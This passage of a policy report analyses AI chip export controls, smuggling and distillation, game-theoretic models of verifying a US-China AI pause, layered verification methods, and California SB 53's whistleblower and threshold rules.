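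When a government closes one route to chips, it changes the value of the others. The inspection game measures the gain from a violation against the best lawful alternative. Suppose smuggled chips would be worth $100 million to a company, net of their price, and lawful rentals $80 million. The gain from smuggling is then only $20 million. If a detected smuggler loses that gain and pays a $100 million penalty, deterrence requires a detection probability above 20/120, or about 17%.

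If a new rule ends the rentals and the next-best lawful option is worth $40 million, the gain from smuggling rises to $60 million. The detection probability needed to deter smuggling becomes 60/160, or 38%, although the penalty and the smuggled chips are unchanged. A government that closes a lawful route therefore has to improve its enforcement against smuggling to keep deterrence at the same level.

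Higher black-market prices offset some of this. If demand raises the price of the smuggled chips by $30 million, the buyer's gain falls to $30 million and the required probability to 23%. But the extra money goes to the smugglers, who now have more reason to take risks.

Recent prices are consistent with this pattern. On 9 November 2026, ten days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota and that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost as much as $2.8 million on the black market. The timing does not prove that the quota raised prices, since cards that Chinese companies could buy lawfully were also running short.

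### What is known about smuggling and distillation

The evidence on smuggling includes estimates of its scale and suspicions about named companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If they were all H100s, which use about 1.6 kilowatts each including cooling, that would be around 900,000 chips, close to the top of Scher and colleagues' range for 2025. The number would be lower if many were newer chips, which use more power each but also compute faster.

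Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Years earlier, CSIS reported that SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, had been accused of using intermediaries to buy banned components. Neither report is a finding that the company broke the law. BIS has officially concluded that five countries pose a higher risk of diversion, but this does not establish that any particular company smuggled chips.

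The legal status of some past rentals is also disputed. Tan called them lawful, and BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support that view. Morrison Foerster warns that, in the new rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data-centre arrangements. Counting every Chinese use of restricted chips abroad as smuggling would therefore overstate the number of violations and obscure how much companies relied on apparently lawful rentals.

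Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to tenfold. With a tenfold cut, a company with 750 H100s could produce a model in 13 months that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP. Chip controls make this saving more valuable but do not directly restrict access to models. ChinaTalk noted in 2024 that US policy did not stop American developers from selling model access in China.

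American companies allege that Chinese competitors have distilled their models without permission. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the accusers hold the account records that could show an organised campaign. Similar answers from two models are weaker evidence than those records, because a developer may have trained on public text that another model wrote. Even a proven campaign might violate a company's terms of use without violating an export control.

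### Lost business and lost sight

The new rule already appears to be costly for cloud companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Providers may recover some of this if BIS grants licences or they find other customers. But Tan reports that many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years, so replacing them could be difficult.

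Data-centre owners may also turn to Chinese chips to avoid American checks. Tan thinks this could weaken American influence over technical standards in Southeast Asia, although Chinese suppliers currently have few chips to export. China could also retaliate, for example by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025 after the United States extended its controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. Tan adds that the United States can carry out a threat to cut off cloud access only once, since later threats will have less force if Chinese companies respond by developing their own chips.

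Restricting remote access may also make it harder for the United States to see what Chinese companies are training. Its intelligence agencies can obtain information about foreign customers from American cloud providers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but they have less access to data centres in China. ChinaTalk made a similar argument, suggesting that it may sometimes be better to keep observing customers who could switch to foreign clouds than to cut them off.

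This argument is stronger for American data centres than for the Southeast Asian ones that the rule mainly affects. Tan suspects that Chinese companies preferred to rent chips outside the US because US agencies have more power to collect intelligence inside the country. If the rule pushes some of these companies into American data centres, the US government could learn more about their work, provided it asks cloud providers for the information. It will probably learn less if they switch to smuggled chips in China.

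## A model of two states: detection speed against the gain from a head start

When two governments agree to limit AI, no court can fine either of them for breaking the agreement. A state that breaks it mainly risks ending the agreement, because its rival may resume development too. That risk deters a violation only if the rival would find out before the violator's lead is decisive.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan adds this deadline to the inspection game. Gan wants to test proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

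### Players, payoffs and timing

The model has two states, a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. Under the agreement, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either state can secretly keep making its AI more capable.

In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out alone. Advancing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Gan sets the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. In a catastrophe, both states lose the value of survival and control but still bear their costs. If both pause, each expects 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A state that advances alone and unanswered expects 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

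| A state's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each state gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever its rival does. Without monitoring, both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control.

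Monitoring changes the game, which then runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each state pays for the monitoring.
3. Each state pauses or secretly advances, without knowing what the other has chosen.
4. If only one advances and monitors find out within the response window, the other state can restart its own programme, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0.
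5. If the window closes first, the violator gets 3.2 and its rival 0.6.

For a cheating follower, the window is the time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level of capability. This is 12 months at the start of the pause, twice the six-month lag, because the follower has learned much of what it knows from the leader. As the gap closes, less is left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. Gan simply assumes a 12-month window for a cheating leader.

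### The chance of a timely finding

Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if a state were cheating, and w the window in months. Divide each month into n short intervals. The chance of no finding in one interval is about 1 − m/n, so the chance of none in the whole window is (1 − m/n)^(nw). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. The detection probability over the window is therefore

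P = 1 − e^(−mw)

A secret advance pays 3.2 if no finding arrives in time and 1.0 if one does. Complying pays 2.5. Both states have already paid for the monitoring, so its cost does not affect the choice. Complying is at least as good when

e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.68

This requires a detection probability of at least 32%. With a gain of 0.7 from cheating and a penalty of 1.5 from losing the agreement, the earlier deterrence condition gives the same answer. Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ 0.383, so for a 12-month window, m must be at least about 0.032.

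At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 1/m, or 31 months. But findings arrive at random, and about a third of the time one comes within the 12-month deadline.

Parshall's visit counts suggest how much inspection this rate would take. A 95% chance of finding one of 13 hidden sites within two years corresponds to an m of about 0.125, nearly four times the minimum. But achieving it would take tens of thousands of visits a year by the country's own authorities, who in this game may be working for the violator. If the 20 international inspections a year in MIRI's draft treaty went to random buildings, m would be only about 0.009, less than a third of the minimum, even with 1,313 hidden sites to find.

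The formula also assumes that detection is equally likely in every month of a secret programme. If some programmes are hidden well enough to evade every inspection, as some simulated training runs went undetected by the power meter, a longer window helps less than the formula implies.

### What both states will pay for

In Gan's example, each state pays 27m for monitoring. Cooperation is worth 2.5 and racing 1.0, so neither state will pay more than 1.5, which limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if the minimum m that deters is no higher than this limit. At the start of the pause, that minimum is 0.032, which leaves each state with 1.64 after paying for monitoring.

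Once the unit cost rises from 27 to about 47, the minimum exceeds the maximum. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but at least one government would prefer the race to paying for them. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, but inspectors may also learn military secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because transparency can threaten a state's security. If governments valued the lost secrecy as highly as the direct cost, the total would be 54 and no agreement would be possible.

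Affordable monitoring does not guarantee an agreement either. If each state expects the other to race, each state's best response is still to race, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium alongside cooperation.

### Deterring a state and assuring its rival

With the minimum monitoring, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. A state that calculates as the model assumes will not try, because the 32% risk of losing the agreement cancels out the expected gain. The rival state may find this hard to accept, since its own security depends on having judged the first state's payoffs correctly.

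Suppose one state secretly values control at 8 instead of the assumed 4. By Gan's formulas, deterring it takes a 50% chance of detection. Monitoring designed for a value of 4 would give only 32%, so this state would cheat, with a 68% chance of success. The agreement might fail even if the mistake were corrected, because deterring this state takes an m of 0.058, slightly more than the 0.056 its rival would accept.

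A government that wants assurance could instead demand that any secret advance be likely to fail, whatever the other side's motives. To keep the chance of success below β, m must be at least ln(1/β)/w. The table applies this formula to a 12-month window.

| Chance that a secret advance succeeds | Findings needed per month | Average wait for a finding | Cost to each state (limit 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
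| 68% | 0.032 | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 17 months | 1.56 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 9 months | 3.12 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5 months | 5.18 |

In this example, the states can afford enough monitoring for deterrence, but not enough to reduce the chance of success even to 50%. Reducing it to 10% would require monitoring to cost less than a third as much. Cheaper inspections are therefore more valuable for assurance than the deterrence condition suggests.

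False findings would make assurance even harder. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but most of the detectors described earlier raise false alarms. If monitors wrongly accused a compliant state once every five years on average, and each accusation restarted the race, a 36-month pause would have a 45% chance of collapsing without any violation. Governments would need time to check a finding before acting on it, which would leave less of the response window for the response itself.

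The window could be much shorter than a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a case in which breaking the rules at scale, even briefly, lets a state do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage before others can respond. An agreement that relies only on verification would then be unstable. If verification were close to real time, though, it would be unstable only if the decisive act took just hours. By Gan's formula, a one-day window needs more than 11 findings a month, which would cost over 200 times what either state would pay. Occasional inspections could not meet that requirement, but continuous automatic checks, or chips that enforce the agreed rules themselves, might.

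Negotiators could also lengthen the window by setting the limit lower. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, borrows this idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay recommends pausing AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. If that estimate were wrong, governments might still have a year to react. In Gan's example, a 24-month window would halve the monitoring needed. But the essay's guess is that AI is only one to two years from fully automating its own research, so a window this long would require destroying some existing models. Governments and companies that depend on those models would presumably resist.

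### How growing compute shortens the window

Even if both states comply, the window shrinks. They stop advancing their models but keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but that diminishing returns make research capacity double only once a year.

| Months into the pause | Window in months | Minimum m | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
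| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement reaches its limit at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. The leader's visible lead is still the same as when the pause began, so it is a poor guide to how safe the agreement is.

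A fixed detection standard can fail for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

Plan A's five-year pause would last far longer than the period in this example. The window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so it would shrink more slowly under a treaty that also restricted new chips. MIRI's plan to track every new chip from the factory could therefore help even if inspectors never found all the old ones, provided governments also stopped or slowed production.

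### Different payoffs and more equal rivals

The date of month 18.9 depends heavily on Gan's inputs. Each row below changes the example in one respect.

| Change | Last month in which both states would keep cooperating |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
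| The leader expects 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both states do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The states are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

A small advantage for the leader shortens the agreement by eight months because it gives the follower less to gain from cooperating. The follower then spends less on monitoring and has more reason to cheat. Equal compute is worse for the agreement, because a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. American chip controls might therefore make an agreement with China easier to sustain by keeping China's compute lower, though Gan does not model the political damage the controls could do to negotiations.

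Safety research helps because it makes a pause less dangerous and therefore more valuable. In the table's version, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises each state's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. That small increase adds more than six months.

A more dangerous race raises the value of cooperation, but it also makes a state less willing to answer a violation by racing. In the example, restarting has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has a payoff of 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were above about 53% instead of 40%, waiting would have the higher payoff. The violator would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

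Gan finds the same problem in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the risks are much higher and racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to 10.4. If the risk from racing is 28%, the threat is credible at once, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts a few days.

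One of Gan's assumptions may make cheating look too attractive. In the game, a follower that overtakes the paused leader wins the full prize. In the underlying simulation, however, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower therefore gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to coerce its rival.

### RAND's models of the race

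A state might also not want to cheat if it were sure its rival would comply. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows when this is true. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the report's model, two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI first.

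The winner receives A and the other country B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries each lose c because of the extra danger. The expected gain from a head start is (0.5 − x)(A − B). When this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When c is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious too.

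The table shows one country's payoffs for the illustrative values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. With these values, the head start is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Shared cost | Country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 10 | Cautious | 60 | 34 |
| c = 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| c = 25 | Cautious | 60 | 19 |
| c = 25 | Accelerate | 51 | 35 |

With a shared cost of 25, a country does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious, but still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Under these payoffs, caution is the better choice if the chance that the rival is cautious exceeds 16/25, or 64%. If the shared cost were 50, the threshold would be 32%. Verification therefore only needs to convince each country that the other is being cautious, whereas in Gan's main example it has to deter cheating.

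In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection to a pause, as quoted by the Center for American Progress: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That reasoning holds in both of RAND's games, but proof that China had paused would affect them differently. It would remove the objection in the coordination game and make racing ahead more tempting in the prisoner's dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In RAND's model, that is true only if both governments believe the shared danger outweighs the gain from a head start.

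Abraham and colleagues call for robust ways to verify commitments but do not include a detection probability or a monitoring cost in their payoffs. Their model can show when two countries would want an agreement, but not whether they could afford to check compliance. They also assume that both countries see the risks the same way, which may make agreement look easier than it is.

They also study a game repeated until AGI arrives. Each country is cautious until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely in any one round and mutual caution brings better returns in the meantime than a race. If AGI could arrive soon, the threat of punishment is weak because there may be no future rounds. Each country must also be able to detect the other's acceleration in order to punish it.

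*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but its equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Repeated play therefore hurts cooperation in Root's model, whereas it helps under some conditions in Abraham and colleagues' model.

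Whether states could deter each other by threatening sabotage is also disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, discusses a proposal for rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. It argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China can carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Gan's threat is much easier to carry out, because a government only has to resume its own research.

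Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating risks from misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems. Abraham and colleagues also find that greater danger favours cooperation. They assume that one accelerating country creates all the danger, so a rival adds none by joining the race and always has reason to join. But in Gan's example, a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. The more danger a second racer adds, the more likely a government is to let a violator win, and the less its threat to restart deters violations.

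## Layered verification: adding whistleblowers, inspections and model evaluations

Billing records, power meters and random site visits each miss some violations. Inspectors could combine several methods that fail for different reasons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on agreements between rival states, proposes six "layers" of this kind. It covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months.

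### Four things to check

In the proposal, owners of large clusters declare what hardware they have and what they used it for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
3. Known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden cluster.

A violator has to defeat only one of these checks and will probably choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors would detect 70% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters. A state planning a banned run would build a hidden cluster, and better checks on declarations would not raise its 20% risk of detection.

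This rule is only approximate. A hidden cluster may cost too much, or a violator may split undeclared work across several places so that each part looks insignificant. Baker and colleagues suggest countering such splitting by setting the limit for each check at, for example, half the overall limit.

A layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four checks. If one layer worked perfectly, inspectors would not need the others.

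| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data produced a model | Versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Computation that the declared work does not explain | Needs more research and possibly millions of devices |
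| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the same work | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | States already have agencies for this |

### Chips, taps and sensors

The first layer depends on secure boot, a feature that prevents a chip from starting without approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of everything it runs. A stricter version would stop the chip from running banned work, so even a hidden cluster would be useless to a violator.

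Chip-based verification is difficult because the violator owns the chips and can attack them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Engineers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, so flawed chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. A network tap, for example, records a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Capturing all of it would require manufacturers to redesign connections that they now package with the chips. Inspectors also cannot use encrypted data without the key.

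The sensor layer goes further than the power meter described earlier, which was used only to detect the regular pattern of power use in training. Inspectors would use power and other measurements to estimate how many operations a data centre performed, then subtract those needed for the declared work. They would also rerun random parts of that work on trusted computers to confirm that it was real.

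The estimates would be imprecise. If inspectors could account for the work of 100,000 H100s to within 5%, up to 5,000 chips could be doing undeclared work. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in two months. Greater precision might require a sensor on every chip instead of one on each rack of servers.

### People who know about the violation

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. The published papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these figures exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

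Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^287, or 94%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A violator therefore has good reason to keep the group small and to choose loyal people, who would each be less likely to report.

A government that watches its researchers could block their calls and messages, so Baker and colleagues would require relevant employees to regularly visit an office that inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also read their employer's declarations about the employees' work, and someone who knew nothing of a violation might still notice that a declaration was false.

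Interviews might also expose a group that has agreed to lie, since its members may give inconsistent answers. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists lie-detector research among 28 possible ways to verify a ban on some AI research, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

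Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's consent, but other countries may find the agencies' evidence hard to check. Countries with weaker agencies could rely on rivals such as the United States and China, which would presumably watch each other under a shared agreement.

These three layers also protect the technical ones. Disabling a chip's security features takes specialists, and secretly changing its design would normally require approval from several people. Any of these people could report the tampering.

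This advantage may shrink as AI systems take over engineering work, because fewer people will know what a project is doing. Managers and data-centre workers would probably remain, though they may know less about the models than the engineers did.

### How detection probabilities combine

Suppose three layers would detect a given violation with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.294. The combined detection probability is then

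1 − 0.294 ≈ 0.71

The deterrence condition requires a penalty of about 0.42 times the gain when the layers are combined, compared with 1.5 times the gain for the best single layer, which has a detection probability of 0.4.

But the layers may miss the same violations. If the two weaker layers detect only violations that the best one also detects, the combined probability of detection is still 0.4.

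An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose half of all violators are so careful that no layer detects them. To keep the same averages, the layers must detect the other half with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Together they would miss 3% of that half, but they would detect only 48% of all violators. Adding more layers of the same kind could not raise that above 50%.

| How the three layers fail | Combined detection probability | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
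| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 71% | 0.42 |
| All miss the most careful half | 48% | 1.07 |
| The weaker two add nothing to the best one | 40% | 1.5 |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence could all fail against a small, loyal team. A power sensor does not depend on the team's loyalty, so adding one to a whistleblower programme may help more than adding interviews, even if interviews are more effective on their own.

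False alarms also accumulate. If three independent layers each wrongly flag 2% of compliant sites, together they flag nearly 6%. Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, then investigating the flagged site more closely. The owner would have to turn off the chips during the investigation only in extreme cases.

### California's protection for whistleblowers

California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

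A smaller group, called "covered employees", can also report dangers that break no law. They are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether this means most employees who work on safety and security or only a small team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

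The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a new and uncertain risk meets this standard.

Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever makes a report. They must also give a quarterly summary to officers and directors, except those a report implicates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

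Contractors have no such protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee's lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent, since a court can award damages and legal fees.

Rewards could make reporting more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle and three whistleblowers received $83 million. Small fines limit such rewards, so they weaken detection as well as punishment. If California offered the same share of its $1 million maximum fine, a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 per violation, which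 may not compensate for a lost career at an AI company.

### Companies that stay below the threshold

SB 53's $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that also cross the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so it does not close the gap below that threshold. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue test.

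A company could spend heavily on AI without becoming a frontier developer. At the price Erben and colleagues estimate, a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $63 million. The company could do eight of these runs in a year for about $500 million, and none would exceed the threshold.

A legislature could close this gap by covering any company that exceeds either the compute threshold or a limit on annual AI spending. Spending includes the cost of failed experiments, teacher models and synthetic data, which some compute counts leave out. Companies would then be much less able to avoid coverage by splitting a run or training slightly smaller models.

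A spending limit would still miss a small laboratory that trained a dangerous model cheaply. It would also burden some large companies whose AI is harmless. A revenue limit has a further weakness, because a new company can spend billions of dollars from investors before it sells much.

The California legislature recognised part of this problem in SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

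### Testing the models themselves

Regulators can test a released model without knowing how much compute its developer used. Capability evaluations are therefore the most direct way to detect dangerous models trained with little compute, and the European Commission could use the results to designate a model that falls below its compute threshold. RAND's study of cloud reporting recommends combining compute-based tools with others.

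Evaluations could also reveal hidden work. Scher suggests looking for capability gains that a developer's declared research does not explain. Inspectors could use such gains to decide where to ask questions, but a gain would not prove a violation, since the developer may have made a lawful discovery.

Evaluators may still miss a dangerous capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that models trained at greater scale may have new or stronger capabilities that tests do not reveal. This is a reason to keep the compute threshold as well, so that regulators can test the largest models more thoroughly even when the first results look safe.

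A dishonest developer might also recognise the evaluators and show them a different model. Public testing would miss models that a company uses only internally, for example to speed up its own research. Inspectors can rely on test results only if they confirm that they have the right model and that the developer is not hiding another, so they still need the checks on declarations and undeclared work.

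### Following the money

Financial records could help inspectors find undeclared hardware. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare these reports with customs data. In a bribery case, one bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to discover an international scheme and seize more than $100 million.

This would work best for large projects. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 13 hidden sites in Parshall's smallest example would need about $6.5 million of chips, which several companies could buy without attracting attention. The network of 1,313 sites would need more than $650 million of chips, which would be much harder to explain as ordinary office equipment.

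Shell companies can hide who is buying, and a developer that already owns its chips may make no new purchases. Baker and colleagues therefore treat financial audits as a supplement to the six layers. Forged accounts are also easier to expose if an accountant can safely report them.

### Secrets, costs and the power to switch off chips

AI companies may resist inspections because a model's parameters are valuable and easy to copy. Baker and colleagues propose letting inspectors test a model on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers, and the company would control what information left the cluster. In the strictest version, the only information released would be whether the model complied.

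The UK AI Security Institute has already tried a similar technique, using confidential computing to run private safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. The pilot shows that such tests are possible with a willing developer, but a rival state would have far more reason and ability to attack the hardware.

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Readers have to trust the company's judgment unless an authority examines the full version.

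Cost is a serious objection to chip replacement but less so to some other measures. Inspectors need records of a model's inputs and outputs to check how a company used it. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing these records would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model. Whistleblower programmes are also cheap compared with millions of sensors.

With chips that refuse banned work, whoever controls the approvals could shut down a rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to safety. Requiring several parties to agree to a shutdown would reduce this risk, but one of them could then protect a violator by refusing. Baker and colleagues also describe a system in which inspectors could see every approval but not block any, which would weaken enforcement but make abuse less likely.

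They also limit monitoring to large-scale computing, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer users. As a result, inspectors may miss dangerous work that needs only a few chips.

### Research that needs few chips

Better training methods often come from small experiments. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would allow twice as many chips without registration, and eight of them running at 40% utilisation would perform 10^21 operations in under four days. Scher considers clusters this small effectively undetectable.

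Expertise may be more of a limit than chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that inspectors could concentrate on them and their employers. Auditors could work permanently inside the leading laboratories, much as inspectors have been stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers also need larger experiments to learn whether an idea that works on a few chips will work in a frontier model, and these experiments are easier to detect.

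Making some research illegal would discourage many people even if inspectors rarely caught anyone. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level but calls the figure speculative. The remaining researchers might be the most determined, and AI systems could do much of the work. Monitoring those systems would raise fewer privacy objections than monitoring people, but anyone with a copy of one could run it in secret.

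Some of Scher's proposals would be very intrusive, such as software that lets inspectors monitor researchers' work computers. A government could use the same software to suppress research it disliked for other reasons. Overseeing a few large laboratories is easier to justify than watching everyone with the relevant skills.

### Falling costs and safeguards after release

Any research that continues will make training cheaper. In Sytsma's model, each person or organisation compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, demand outgrows the access the government will allow, so enforcement becomes harder even if the rules stay the same.

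Suppose five organisations would pay $90 million for a dangerous capability, 20 would pay at least $30 million and 80 would pay at least $10 million. If the cost starts at $90 million and falls by two-thirds a year, the number of organisations with a reason to acquire it rises from five to 80 in two years. A government that can track only 50 would lose control during the second year. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Sytsma's study.

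Export controls and cloud rules can raise the cost, but in this example doubling it would delay the problem by less than eight months, and a tenfold increase would delay it by only about two years. Neither increase would do much to deter an organisation that valued the capability at $1 billion. The controls mainly affect organisations for which the capability is barely worth its price.

Sytsma recommends using this time to prepare for wider access. Governments can gain more time by choosing enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of potential violators increases. The cost of tracking chips at a few factories may grow more slowly than the cost of visiting every possible hiding place.

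In the long run, Sytsma would shift attention from models to the other things someone needs to cause harm with them, which for a biological attack might include laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA. These inputs may stay scarce after capable models become cheap, and controls on them would work regardless of how much compute went into a model. They would do less against a cyberattack, which may need little beyond the model and an internet connection.

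Incident reports could show which of these safeguards are failing. California requires frontier developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. But the requirement covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although the state encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Most of the incidents listed in the law also involve harm that has already happened.
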